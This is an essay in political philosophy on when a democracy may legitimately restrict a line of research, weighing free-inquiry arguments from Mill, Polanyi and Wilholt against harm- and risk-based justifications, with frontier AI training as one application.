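# When a democracy may legitimately restrict a line of research

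## What it means to restrict research, and what makes a restriction legitimate

A government that objects to an experiment can stop funding it or make it a crime. If the government only withdraws funding, a researcher who finds a private donor can carry on. If the experiment is a crime, the researcher may go to prison, and perhaps the donor too. Liberal democracies have used both methods, and several in between, while also holding that the state ought to protect free inquiry. When they may restrict research is an old question in political philosophy and constitutional law, and people often confuse whether a restriction is wise with whether it is legitimate. A restriction is wise if it prevents more harm than it causes, and legitimate if the state has the right to make and enforce it. A legislature can have the right to pass an unwise rule, and an official with no legal power over laboratories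 would act illegitimately by closing one, even if closing it prevented an epidemic.

### The instruments and whom they bind

A restriction on research is any state measure that stops or limits a kind of research. The mildest restrictions govern only how the research is done, such as how a laboratory must contain a virus or what volunteers must be told before they consent to a trial. These conditions apply to anyone who does the work, but a state sometimes attaches them only to its grants, and then a company spending its own money can ignore them.

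Researchers who lose public funding are still legally free to continue their work. The value of that freedom depends on the field. A physicist who needs a particle accelerator has no realistic source of funding except the state, whereas a drug company may barely notice the cut. International human rights law limits such cuts. A UN treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, obliges states to respect the freedom that research needs. *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets that duty and contains a strong presumption against removing programmes on which science depends. Under the comment, a state that removes one must show that the cut is necessary and proportionate, and may keep it only while the necessity lasts. The committee's comments are guidance and do not bind courts, and the United States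 has signed but not ratified the treaty.

Licensing reverses the default by forbidding the work until an official approves it. It binds public and private researchers alike, and because officials decide on particular people and projects, its severity depends a good deal on who those officials are. Control of publication allows the experiment but limits what the researchers may tell others. The state may delay a paper, remove details of method, restrict it to vetted experts or forbid it. This binds authors and journals directly, but it also affects scientists who had no part in the work and would have read the paper.

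A moratorium, or pause, is a restriction with an end date or stated conditions for ending. It binds the same people as the instrument used to impose it, such as a funding rule or a statute. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause itself applied to people with federal money, whereas a pause by statute could apply to everyone. When scientists agree among themselves to pause, nobody is using state power, so the question of legitimacy in this sense doesn't arise. The strictest restriction is a criminal ban, which binds everyone in the territory and can lead to punishment for junior technicians as well as institutions. Even a ban normally applies only within a country's borders, and some stem cell researchers have moved to countries with more permissive laws.

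This order of severity is only rough. A small fine for one obscure procedure may trouble fewer people than the loss of all public money for a whole discipline.

### Three routes from research to harm

Which instrument makes sense depends on how the research could cause harm. Sometimes the experiment itself is dangerous, as when a technician catches an altered virus through a torn glove and takes it home to her family. Sometimes the product is dangerous, such as a drug that injures patients after it goes on sale. And sometimes the danger lies in what the researchers learn. In 2005 scientists published the completed genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Anyone with the skill and equipment could in principle use it to rebuild the virus. Writers on risk call this an information hazard, meaning a risk that comes from the spread of true knowledge.

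Better gloves do not prevent the misuse of a published genetic sequence. Defenders of free research often prefer product regulation because it can wait until somebody wants to sell something, but that is too late to prevent a laboratory accident.

The UN committee draws a similar line between limits on the applications, process and content of research. It accepts the need for some limits on applications, to keep products safe, and on the process, especially to protect human subjects. For limits on content, it places a "strict burden of justification" on the state. These categories can overlap. A state that forbids an experiment because of what the result would reveal is limiting the process in order to limit content, and a government with something to hide has a strong incentive to describe the ban as only a limit on the process.

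The question now arises for frontier AI training, the large computing runs that produce the most capable AI models. Campaigners and legislators have proposed pausing, licensing or banning it, arguing that the results could endanger people everywhere. The kind of restriction they propose is hard to classify because a training run is at once an experiment, a stage in making a product and a source of knowledge.

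### Legitimacy as distinct from wisdom

In the descriptive sense of "legitimacy", which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in its right to rule, a belief that an opinion poll could measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, philosophers mostly use the word normatively, for a standard that even a popular government may fail.

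John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave the best-known liberal version of the standard. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, citizens may use coercive power over one another only in accordance with a constitution whose essentials "all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse". Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker demand than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. The principle applies to the constitution rather than to each statute, so a law about laboratories has a good claim to legitimacy if a parliament passes it under an acceptable constitution, even when the law is a poor one.

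For constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, Rawls also required public reason, meaning justification by considerations that citizens with different moral and religious views could all accept. His principle doesn't settle whether freedom of research is one of those essentials, and Edward Song notes in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy* that Rawls said little to develop or explain the principle. A plausible reading is that a ban on investigating some question touches freedom of thought and therefore needs public reasons, while a rule about ventilation does not. Rawls's successors also disagree about what counts as a shared justification. Some require a reason that every reasonable person can endorse, while others, including Gerald Gaus, require only that each person have some reason of their own to accept the decision. If religious citizens support a ban on religious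 grounds and secular citizens support it on grounds of safety, the ban could pass Gaus's version, but under the stricter version the safety grounds would have to be enough to justify it.

Democratic theorists put more weight on how a law was made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on democracy, Thomas Christiano argues that citizens disagree about what the law should be, and that voting under fair rules gives each of them an equal say. Someone who ignores the result because she is sure it is mistaken claims a larger say than everyone else. So a biologist who thinks a ban is misguided may campaign for its repeal, but she wrongs her fellow citizens if she continues the research in secret. C.L. Ten points out in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that, on this view, citizens have a duty to obey even a wrong decision, so long as it does not violate the equality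 on which the procedure rests.

Theorists differ about how much that last condition protects. One narrow account protects only the rights that democracy needs to function, such as political speech and association. Most laboratory work would presumably fall outside it, except where the findings inform public debate. Thomas Christiano's account is broader. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that a single principle, the public equality of citizens, grounds both democracy and liberal rights, and that a majority violating those rights therefore undermines its own authority.

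The argument from equal say applies best to statutes. Many restrictions on research come instead from a ministry or funding agency. No elected member voted on the particular rule, so officials have to point to a law that gave them the power to make it. Even for statutes, fair procedure explains why citizens should comply better than it explains what a legislature may enact. Determining what it may enact requires a test of the law's substance.

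### The harm principle

The classic liberal test comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. Mill applied the rule to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties.

The harm principle, which allows a state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others, easily justifies some restrictions on research. A rule that keeps a pathogen inside the building protects the neighbours, and a consent rule protects people from experiments they never agreed to. The principle would not justify barring well-informed adults from risky trials solely for their own good, or banning research solely because the majority finds it distasteful. It applies much less to grants, because a state that declines to fund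 research compels nobody.

Mill thought harm to others was necessary to justify interference but not sufficient, because the state must also ask whether interfering does more good than harm. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he argued, the state could rightly forbid its sale, but people also buy it for useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. He preferred labels and a register in which the seller wrote down the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. Research that is both useful and dangerous raises much the same problem.

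Mill's harm principle does not specify how likely a harm must be to justify a restriction. Most dangerous research involves risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The principle also does not settle how far a scientist is responsible for what a stranger later does with her findings.

### The proportionality test

Courts have developed a more detailed test for measures that limit fundamental rights. The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces the British version to a 1986 Canadian judgment, *R v Oakes*. The UK Supreme Court restated the test in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions that the government imposed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The test has four questions, none of them specific to sanctions.

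The court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. Preventing an epidemic qualifies, but sparing a minister embarrassment does not. Few measures fail this test, because governments seldom announce an aim of the second kind.

The measure must be rationally connected to its aim. A law against publishing a method that foreign journals have already printed would have difficulty meeting this requirement. The threshold is low, but in *Shvidler* one judge, Lord Leggatt, dissented because he thought the government had failed to show how freezing a particular businessman's assets would serve its purpose.

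A restriction is necessary only if no less intrusive measure would have worked without compromising the aim. Disputes over restricting research are often about this requirement, and here the order of measures by severity matters. A state that bans an experiment has to explain why licensing would not have been enough, and a state that requires a licence has to explain why safety conditions would not have been. Milder measures usually achieve a little less, however, so the argument is about how much less the state must accept.

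The last question is whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. A restriction may be effective, with no milder alternative, and still do too much harm. When research is restricted, the harm falls on the scientists and on anyone who would have benefited from the work.

Lord Leggatt's dissent objected to the idea of a balance, according to *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (Public Law for Everyone, 2025). He argued that no common measure exists for weighing a wrong to one person against a benefit to society, and that rights exist to limit such trades. He would ask whether the interference is just, given its effect on the person and the strength of the government's reasons. The post doubts that this differs much in practice from the majority's approach, but it might for research. If the feared catastrophe is large enough,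 simple weighing will favour the state however small the probability, whereas a court following Lord Leggatt would still focus on how good the government's reasons are.

The judges also disagreed about who should answer these questions. The majority held that a court makes its own assessment but gives weight to the government's view, and more weight where ministers have greater expertise or democratic responsibility. Lord Leggatt would reserve the final judgment about the balance for independent courts. In a dispute over research, judges have good reason to listen to a health ministry about how a virus spreads, but less reason to defer to it about how much a scientist's freedom is worth. American courts answer similar questions with their own tests, of which strict scrutiny is the hardest for a law to pass.

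### Procedural conditions

A measure can meet all those conditions and still leave researchers exposed to arbitrary decisions by officials. The remaining conditions concern the form of the rule and what happens after it takes effect.

The state should give its reasons in public so that voters and the people under the rule can contest them. Information hazards make this difficult, because fully explaining why a finding is dangerous may reveal the finding. Arien Mack, the editor of Social Research's *Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy* (2010), calls free access to knowledge the bedrock of democratic societies but adds that none of them can function without limits on what can be known. A government can show sensitive evidence to judges or to outside scientists with security clearance. Everyone else must then trust these reviewers, which is a loss even when the secrecy is necessary.

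A restriction must be worded clearly enough for researchers to know in advance what it forbids. The UN committee requires any limit to be set by law, and a vague law barely meets that requirement. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, legislators in five US states proposed bills against human cloning whose definition of cloning arguably covered the birth of identical twins.

A court must be able to review the rule and its application, and must do so seriously. Lord Leggatt complained that judges fail in their duty when they "simply rubber-stamp assertions made by the executive".

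Finally, a restriction should have an end date or a condition for ending, because legislatures are slow to revisit old laws. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found that many ordinary substances do so at high enough doses, but the courts refused to let regulators exempt trivial risks. Congress didn't loosen the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues. A moratorium has a built-in ending, provided that somebody can meet its condition. A pause "until the research is safe" is hard to distinguish from a ban if nobody has specified who decides or what evidence they would need.

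## The case for a strong presumption in favour of free research

Defenders of free inquiry argue that even a state with fair procedures should bear the burden of proof when it wants to restrict research. They think a line of research should go ahead unless officials can show a strong reason to stop it, and that a merely plausible worry is not enough. US policy has included a version of this presumption since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

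Few defenders of free research think the freedom is absolute. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who criticises them in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), grants that even "the faithful" would rule out some methods. They remember the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In a 2025 statement, Freie Universität Berlin likewise held that the search for truth does not justify every means. Defenders oppose the state stopping an inquiry because of its possible findings or where those findings may lead.

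The reason for giving research this protection, but not banking or farming, is less obvious than scientists tend to assume. In *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research* (2006), the philosopher Torsten Wilholt distinguished three grounds for the protection: personal autonomy, the growth of knowledge and democracy. Which research is protected, and from what kinds of interference, depends on which ground a defender relies on.

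### Personal autonomy

People need knowledge to work out what they want and how to get it. Obstructing a person's search for knowledge therefore interferes with how she runs her own life. In the 1790s the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte concluded that everyone has a human right to investigate any object of thought, in any direction and without limit.

The argument from autonomy is a powerful objection to a state that forbids people to read, observe or think. But it gives scientists no claim to public money, which most science now depends on. Wilholt (2012) points out that public roads add to everybody's freedom of movement, yet nobody demands freedom of road-building. Autonomy also has to compete with other values, such as happiness and justice. And the argument is awkward for organisations to use. A drug company has no life of its own to direct, so its lawyers would have to appeal to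 the autonomy of its scientists or customers.

### Fallibility and the growth of knowledge

Mill's argument in *On Liberty* is about opinions, and it begins from the premise that no person, nation or age is infallible. An opinion everyone now rejects may therefore be true. People who silence it are treating their own certainty as absolute, and if they are wrong they deprive everyone, including later generations, of the chance to exchange an error for a truth. Mill adds that a false opinion may still contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it contains none, people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

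Mill accepted that governments cannot wait for certainty before they act, but he argued that people are entitled to act on a belief only while others remain free to refute it. A health ministry may act on the belief that a chemical is safe, but it loses its grounds for confidence if it forbids toxicologists to test the chemical. Mill's argument bears on research because people contest beliefs about nature by testing them.

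Nicolas Gundling, a jurist at Halle, had made a similar argument in 1711. He told his university that the climb to the truth is so rough that even careful people slip, and that nobody would reach the top if the others trampled everyone who stumbled. Wilholt extends this reasoning from opinions to research projects. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which projects will succeed, so it is better for scientists to choose their own and, as a result, pursue many different approaches.

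Kitcher's earlier work on the division of labour in science explains why free choice often doesn't send everyone after the same fashionable idea. Scientists get credit for being first. If forty equally good teams are pursuing an approach that is certain to work, a newcomer has about one chance in forty of being first. A neglected approach with a one-in-ten chance of working is then a better bet for her, and if she takes it, science gains a second approach to the problem.

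Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, developed the case against planning research. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) recounts that a 1935 conversation with the Soviet leader Nikolai Bukharin affected Polanyi deeply. Bukharin held that science exists to serve practical needs and that pursuing truth for its own sake is futile. British socialist scientists around John Desmond Bernal were also proposing to plan research for social benefit.

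In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi compares science to a jigsaw puzzle. Many helpers can finish it quickly if they work in sight of one another and each adds a piece when it fits what the others have placed. A supervisor who assigned the pieces in advance would slow them down, because the right next step depends on steps nobody has taken yet. Polanyi calls practical benefits "doubly unpredictable" because they depend on discoveries that are themselves unpredictable. He gives the example of a BBC broadcast in January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity.

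Wilholt thinks Polanyi went too far. Industrial laboratories and programmes with set topics have produced plenty of innovation, so planners can evidently get some things right. The weaker claim that planning is fallible is enough to support researchers' freedom to choose their methods, but it gives less support to their freedom to choose their questions. The argument also applies only to fields where many teams can try different things at once. Space science can afford only a few missions, so somebody has to pick them. Finally, if freedom is valuable as a means to knowledge, a society has no reason to value it above the knowledge it yields.

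Polanyi's bomb raises a further difficulty, because if nobody can foresee the benefits of research, nobody can foresee the harms either. Ian Wilmut's team wanted to copy animals that produce medical proteins in their milk, but cloning Dolly the sheep was also a large step towards cloning people. So unpredictability alone favours neither freedom nor caution. A defender of free research must also argue that unforeseen results have done more good than harm overall, or that societies can usually cope with the harmful ones after they appear. The history of medicine makes the first claim plausible as an average, but an average is a poor guide to a line of work whose worst outcome would be far worse than anything on record.

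### Democratic self-government

In 1792 the Marquis de Condorcet, reporting to France's revolutionary assembly on education, wrote that no public power should have the authority to prevent "the development of new truths" that contradict its policies or interests. Voters cannot judge a government without knowing what its decisions are likely to do, and they can no longer find this out for themselves. They rely on toxicologists, for example, to tell them whether a pesticide is poisonous. If ministers can decide which toxicology gets done, they can influence the evidence voters use to judge them.

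This ground bears more directly on legitimacy than the other two. A government elected under fair rules has a claim to be obeyed, but that claim weakens if the government has controlled what voters could learn.

Wilholt's example is the Deep Space Climate Observatory, a satellite that Vice-President Al Gore had championed. It was meant to measure how much sunlight the Earth reflects, a disputed quantity in climate science. NASA shelved it when it was almost complete, citing launch costs. The agency was then cancelling other science missions to save money, so the explanation may have been honest. Wilholt suspected political influence because of the Bush administration's record of suppressing climate evidence. It is hard for outsiders to tell a budget cut from censorship in a case like this. The satellite was launched in 2015.

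The democratic argument for free research is strong but narrow. It supports protecting research with foreseeable political relevance, which includes climate science but not most of the search for dark matter. Some other work will turn out to matter politically, but Wilholt answers that if nobody could have foreseen this, nobody could have blocked the work in order to manipulate voters. The argument also justifies protecting science as an institution more than protecting individual scientists. It calls for a separation of powers between the government and whoever decides what to study, so a council of independent experts could turn down a particular researcher's project without violating it.

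By 2010, Wilholt based his case for free research on two major arguments, one from knowledge and one from democracy. In *Scientific freedom* (2010), he concluded that appealing to this freedom should open a public debate about the ends and means of science, and never close one. According to the cover text of his book *Die Freiheit der Forschung*, knowledge has no value in itself, but the freedom to seek it serves so many important goods that no society should give it up lightly. This is still a presumption in favour of free research, though many scientists would want a stronger one.

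### From discussion to experiment

An experiment acts on the world, and Mill wrote that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions." In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Mill wanted people to try out different ways of living, but he thought the freedom to act ends sooner than the freedom of opinion, where it begins to harm others.

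Mill's argument from fallibility protects the question a scientist asks, but not necessarily every means of answering it. The most direct way to find out how much of a poison kills a person is to give it to people, and no reader of Mill thinks he would permit that. Toxicologists use cell cultures and records of accidents instead. Restricting one experiment therefore does little damage to the search for truth if there are other ways to find the answer. If there are no other ways, the state is keeping people from a possible truth and needs a better reason for the restriction.

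Publishing research can also supply the means to do harm. Lawyers distinguish speech that persuades from speech that facilitates, such as instructions for a crime. In 2005 the US government asked a journal to withhold a paper that modelled a terrorist attack on the country's milk supply with botulinum toxin. The editors delayed the paper, then published it after deciding that a terrorist could find everything useful in it through a simple web search. The paper also criticised the dairy industry's poor security, which made it part of public debate. Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*, discusses it as speech that may both persuade and facilitate.

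The US Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether there is a constitutional right to do research. Weinstein proposes that judges first ask whether a restriction affects a fundamental individual right or mainly concerns the general welfare. If it mainly concerns welfare, he thinks elected representatives and the officials they delegate to should decide. Under this approach, a presumption in favour of research could still guide legislators, but judges often would not be entitled to enforce it.

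Brown and Guston (2009), in *Science, Democracy, and the Right to Research*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what kind of right this would be. They prefer an older, republican view of rights as claims to membership of a political community to the usual liberal view of rights as protection against interference. On the republican view, all citizens have a general right to inquire, but it does not cover everything that happens in a laboratory. Scientists who want more protection must show what their work contributes to democracy. Brown, in *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, adds that even a sound right against interference does not settle whether a project is worth doing.

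A "right to research" can serve aims other than free inquiry. In 2004, California voters added a right to conduct stem cell research to the state constitution and set aside $3 billion for the work over ten years. According to Keane's *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, the state hoped to attract researchers who would boost its economy. That may have been good policy, but a right that covers only one branch of biology looks more like an industrial strategy than a protection for free inquiry.

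Kitcher has also used Mill to argue against the presumption. Eigi (2012) explains in *Two Millian Arguments* that Kitcher reads Mill's defence of free expression as meant above all to protect each person's freedom to pursue her own version of the good life. In some fields, he argues, political and intellectual biases push research towards conclusions that threaten that freedom. Research into supposed inborn differences between groups is the obvious candidate. A defender can reply that biased research is best corrected by better research, which a ban would also prevent. This reply works only if the better research reaches people before the biased research harms them.

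### Why bans misfire

Defenders of free research also object on practical grounds that legislatures write bad bans. Their favourite examples come from the panic over human cloning after Dolly the sheep, when legislators in at least 26 US states introduced bills that used at least 14 definitions of cloning. Some bills arguably covered identical twins, and others forbade the cloning of any cell or molecule, which would have criminalised the work of most people in biotechnology. In 2004 Mendocino County in California banned the growing of certain genetically modified organisms through an ordinance that wrongly defined DNA as a "complex protein".

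A political dispute can also block a ban that nearly everyone wants. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning to produce a child, but some members refused to ban it unless the law also banned cloning embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives passed the broader ban in 2001 and again in 2003, the Senate passed neither bill, and the United States ended up with no federal statute against either practice. Negotiations at the United Nations stalled over the same dispute.

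Restrictions on research are also hard to enforce. Inspectors can't easily tell what a private laboratory is doing, especially when the same equipment serves harmless work, and a national law has little effect on a scientist who moves abroad. Laws can also stay in force long after the science behind them is out of date, as the American rule on food additives did for decades. The biologist David Baltimore doubted that anyone could devise workable controls on an area of fundamental research. Lawyers who share his doubts recommend professional codes, guidelines and review before publication. Scientists can revise a code quickly, and a damaged reputation follows a researcher across borders. These lawyers would still accept a narrow legal ban where the risk is extreme and nothing else would avert it.

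This is good evidence that law is a clumsy way to restrict research, though it comes largely from one episode, and many of the worst cloning bills never passed. Some legislatures have done better. Germany has criminally prohibited embryo research since 1991, and whatever the law's merits, German biologists know what it forbids. Most of the failures bear on whether a ban is wise. They bear on its legitimacy only when the wording is too vague to obey or a code of conduct would have worked just as well.

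### The cost of delay

People harmed by a dangerous experiment can be identified and can sue, but people who die because a ban stopped someone from learning to cure their disease will never know it, and neither will their families. If a ban delays by three years a treatment that would save 10,000 people a year, 30,000 people die who would have been saved. No politician has to answer for these deaths, and few voters will campaign for research whose benefits are remote and uncertain.

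Often nobody could have guessed which research was worth protecting. In 1889 two scientists in Germany who were studying digestion removed a dog's pancreas and found that the animal developed diabetes, a result that eventually led to insulin. The enzymes that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA seemed a minor curiosity in the 1960s but later became basic tools of biotechnology. A ban may even block the remedy for the danger that prompted it, since the biologists who study how a pathogen could become deadlier are often trying to make a vaccine.

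How long a ban delays treatments depends partly on other countries. If their scientists continue the research, patients lose less time, but the ban also prevents less harm, unless the danger is local, like a laboratory leak. Duration matters too, so delay is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a six-month pause. But delay alone cannot settle whether a restriction is justified. Clinical trials delay every new drug, and some patients die waiting, yet democracies require the trials because unsafe drugs kill people as well. Delay should be weighed in the last step of the proportionality test, which concerns fair balance. Legislators tend to leave it out because nobody holds them responsible for it.

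### The power to forbid

Defenders also fear that governments would misuse the power to restrict research, and their standard example is Soviet genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the theory of genes and promised to improve crops rapidly by changing the conditions in which they grew. Stalin backed him. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Officials then closed genetics laboratories and dismissed geneticists across the country, and the field recovered only after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

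The Soviet suppression of genetics clearly illustrates Mill's argument. The state was certain of its view, but it was wrong and had silenced the people who could have corrected it. However, Stalin faced no independent courts, free press or competitive elections, and a licensing law in a democracy is very different from what happened to Vavilov.

Abuses in democracies have been milder and easier to reverse. In 2003 members of Congress attacked a series of federal grants for research on human sexuality, all of which had passed peer review. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative campaign group, had compiled the list of objectionable studies. The National Institutes of Health reviewed the grants and found that it had approved them properly, although nobody can count the researchers who quietly chose a safer topic. The danger of abuse is a reason to keep any power to forbid research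 narrow and to have independent bodies apply it. It doesn't show that governments should have no such power, since they can also abuse useful powers such as restaurant inspection.

### The objection to banning advanced AI

All of these arguments have reappeared in the dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Daniel Castro argued against a ban in the American magazine The Dispatch in December 2025. According to a summary by ITIF, the Washington technology think tank that promoted the article, he objects that calls for a ban rest on speculation. He argues that a ban would halt scientific progress, weaken the US economy and security, and break with an American tradition of freedom to think and innovate. He also warns that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. He would have the government monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems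 without restricting the advance of knowledge.

The harm from delay is a prominent concern with AI, which already assists research in medicine, materials and climate science. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a malicious person might use AI to design a new and deadly virus, but scientists might use the same systems to develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one, and a ban would prevent both.

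Castro's case is strongest as a call for evidence and for trying milder measures first. Its weak point is the premise that AI systems are powerful tools and not autonomous threats. That described the systems of 2025, but it has become harder to maintain as companies set AI agents to work for long periods with little supervision. Monitoring incidents also helps only if the early ones are small enough to learn from.

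Goldstein and Salib make a more philosophical version of the case in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They defend markets and democratic government as the best way to manage the far future, including transformative AI, and argue against the belief that new dangers call for radical new institutions. In their view, Marx correctly saw that wages were under pressure and capital was accumulating in few hands, but he wrongly predicted that capitalism would end in crisis. He could not foresee how liberal societies would respond, including by creating the welfare state. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that ultrasound technicians would take the place of coal miners. This reasoning is close to Polanyi's argument that free institutions find answers no planner could have written down beforehand.

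Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical updating. Their argument is also a weaker case against restrictions than it may seem, because a licensing law that an elected parliament passes, and can repeal, is itself an ordinary tool of liberal government. Institutions also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them. People who want a ban on superintelligence believe that the first serious error could leave no chance to correct it, a danger that Marx's factories did not pose.

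Wilholt's three grounds apply unevenly to the companies that train the largest models. The argument from autonomy gives a corporation little support. The argument from the growth of knowledge assumes many independent teams trying different things, but training the largest models is so expensive that, as in space science, only a few organisations can do it. That argument does apply to the much larger number of researchers who work with smaller models. The argument from democracy strongly protects people who study what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, since voters need to know, but it does not obviously require that anyone be free to build a more powerful system.

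Even committed opponents of regulation have accepted that the presumption can be overridden. The policy analyst Dean Ball fears that governments will regulate the wrong problem with the wrong tools, through agencies that the AI industry has captured. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, newer "reasoning" models impressed Ball enough that in 2025 he supported the bill's successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

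## The case for restricting research that endangers others

The presumption in favour of free research is easiest to override when the research endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Few liberals dispute this, since it follows almost directly from Mill's harm principle. But dangerous research usually harms nobody. A laboratory can handle a lethal virus carelessly for twenty years without an accident. If a government could act only after harm occurred, it could not intervene until there was an outbreak.

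### From harm to the risk of harm

Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who worked out the harm principle in most detail, widened it to cover risk. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, he held that there is good reason for a criminal law if it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm "or the unreasonable risk of harm" to other people. Police may stop drunk drivers, for example, even though most of them get home without hitting anyone.

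The wider principle can justify too many restrictions. The philosopher Douglas Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, points out that almost any conduct people object to raises the risk of some harm. Teenagers who drop out of school may be more likely to commit crimes later, so a state that punished them for leaving could claim to be preventing harm. This reasoning applies at least as easily to research, because somebody might misuse almost any discovery.

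So a great deal depends on the word "unreasonable", and in *Harm to Others* (1984) Feinberg offered rules for applying it. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may step in. Legislators must also weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, to the person engaged in it and to everyone else. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would tolerate risk up to the point of clear and present danger. The rules don't fix how much each consideration counts, so two careful legislators could apply them to the same virus and disagree.

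Husak adds firmer limits. In his view, the state may not punish people for risking an outcome unless it could also punish someone who caused that outcome on purpose. A government could not, for example, ban a historian's work because readers might lose their faith, since deliberately talking people out of their faith is not a crime. Husak also requires that the conduct actually raises the chance of the harm and is not too remote from it. And he requires a high degree of blame, in the clearest cases an intention to cause the harm. Careless scientists have no such intention, so imprisoning them is hard to defend on his principles. Licensing is easier to defend, and Feinberg recommended it for pollution, where each polluter alone may do little damage.

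In "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest" (1976), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early argument for bringing research under these ordinary rules. The paper appeared during the American dispute over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms in the laboratory. Mill had already accepted tighter limits on actions than on opinions. Jonas argued that modern scientists learn by acting on the world, so the limits on action apply to their research. Under his argument, scientists have no special immunity but keep the same liberty as everybody else, which is still considerable in a liberal state.

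### Exposing people without their consent

A woman who lives next door to a virus laboratory may think that nobody had the right to endanger her, however well legislators weighed the risk. Even Robert Nozick, who believed that individual rights leave room only for a minimal state, found this complaint hard to handle. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If every risk counts, nobody may drive a car. If only risks above some threshold count, the threshold looks arbitrary, because a theory that forbids stealing even a penny does not treat any wrong as too small to matter.

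Nozick considered letting people take risks with others as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. He thought this fails for acts that spread fear, since people who know that strangers may attack them are afraid even if they have been promised compensation. He settled on a compromise in which a community may forbid an activity that is too risky, but if the activity is an ordinary and important part of people's lives, the community must compensate those whom the ban seriously disadvantages. His example is a person with epilepsy whom the community forbids to drive, and who then needs another way to get around.

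Virology is not an ordinary part of most lives, so a virologist has a weaker claim to compensation than the driver. Still, it seems fair that people who gain safety by restricting others should bear part of the resulting loss, and a government could act on this by finding other funded work for the staff of a laboratory it closes. Compensating the victims of research, however, has a limit. If an experiment killed everybody, no one would be left to pay or receive the money. Gregory Keating, who writes on accident law, observes that negligence law relies on money damages without trying to price a death in full. He argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against mild ones that heal.

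The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what can override it. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to use the roads in return. The criterion doesn't require everyone's consent, because a rule of unanimous consent would let a single frightened neighbour stop a town from building a hospital. But the people exposed to the risk must benefit from the system. A vaccine laboratory could meet this condition if the people living around it will receive the vaccine, but not if its owners sell only to richer countries, however large the total benefit.

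Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that theories of this kind offer a real alternative to adding up harms and benefits. She argues that many of them do the same thing under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks. The second objection does not apply to Hansson's criterion, which permits driving. The first is harder to answer, because the only way to tell whether a system works to a villager's advantage is to add up her expected gains and losses. But that sum leaves out everyone else, so a large gain to strangers cannot offset her loss, which matters when the people at risk are few or poor.

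### The expected-harm rule

The sum that Fried has in mind is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that a line of research causes a disaster, *H* the size of the harm and *B* the benefit the public gives up if the research stops. The state should then restrict the research when

*p* × *H* > *B*.

Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, the same as for an act that is certain to kill 8,000 people. A rule that compares expected deaths with lives saved would permit both if each saved 10,000 other lives, and forbid both if each saved only 5,000.

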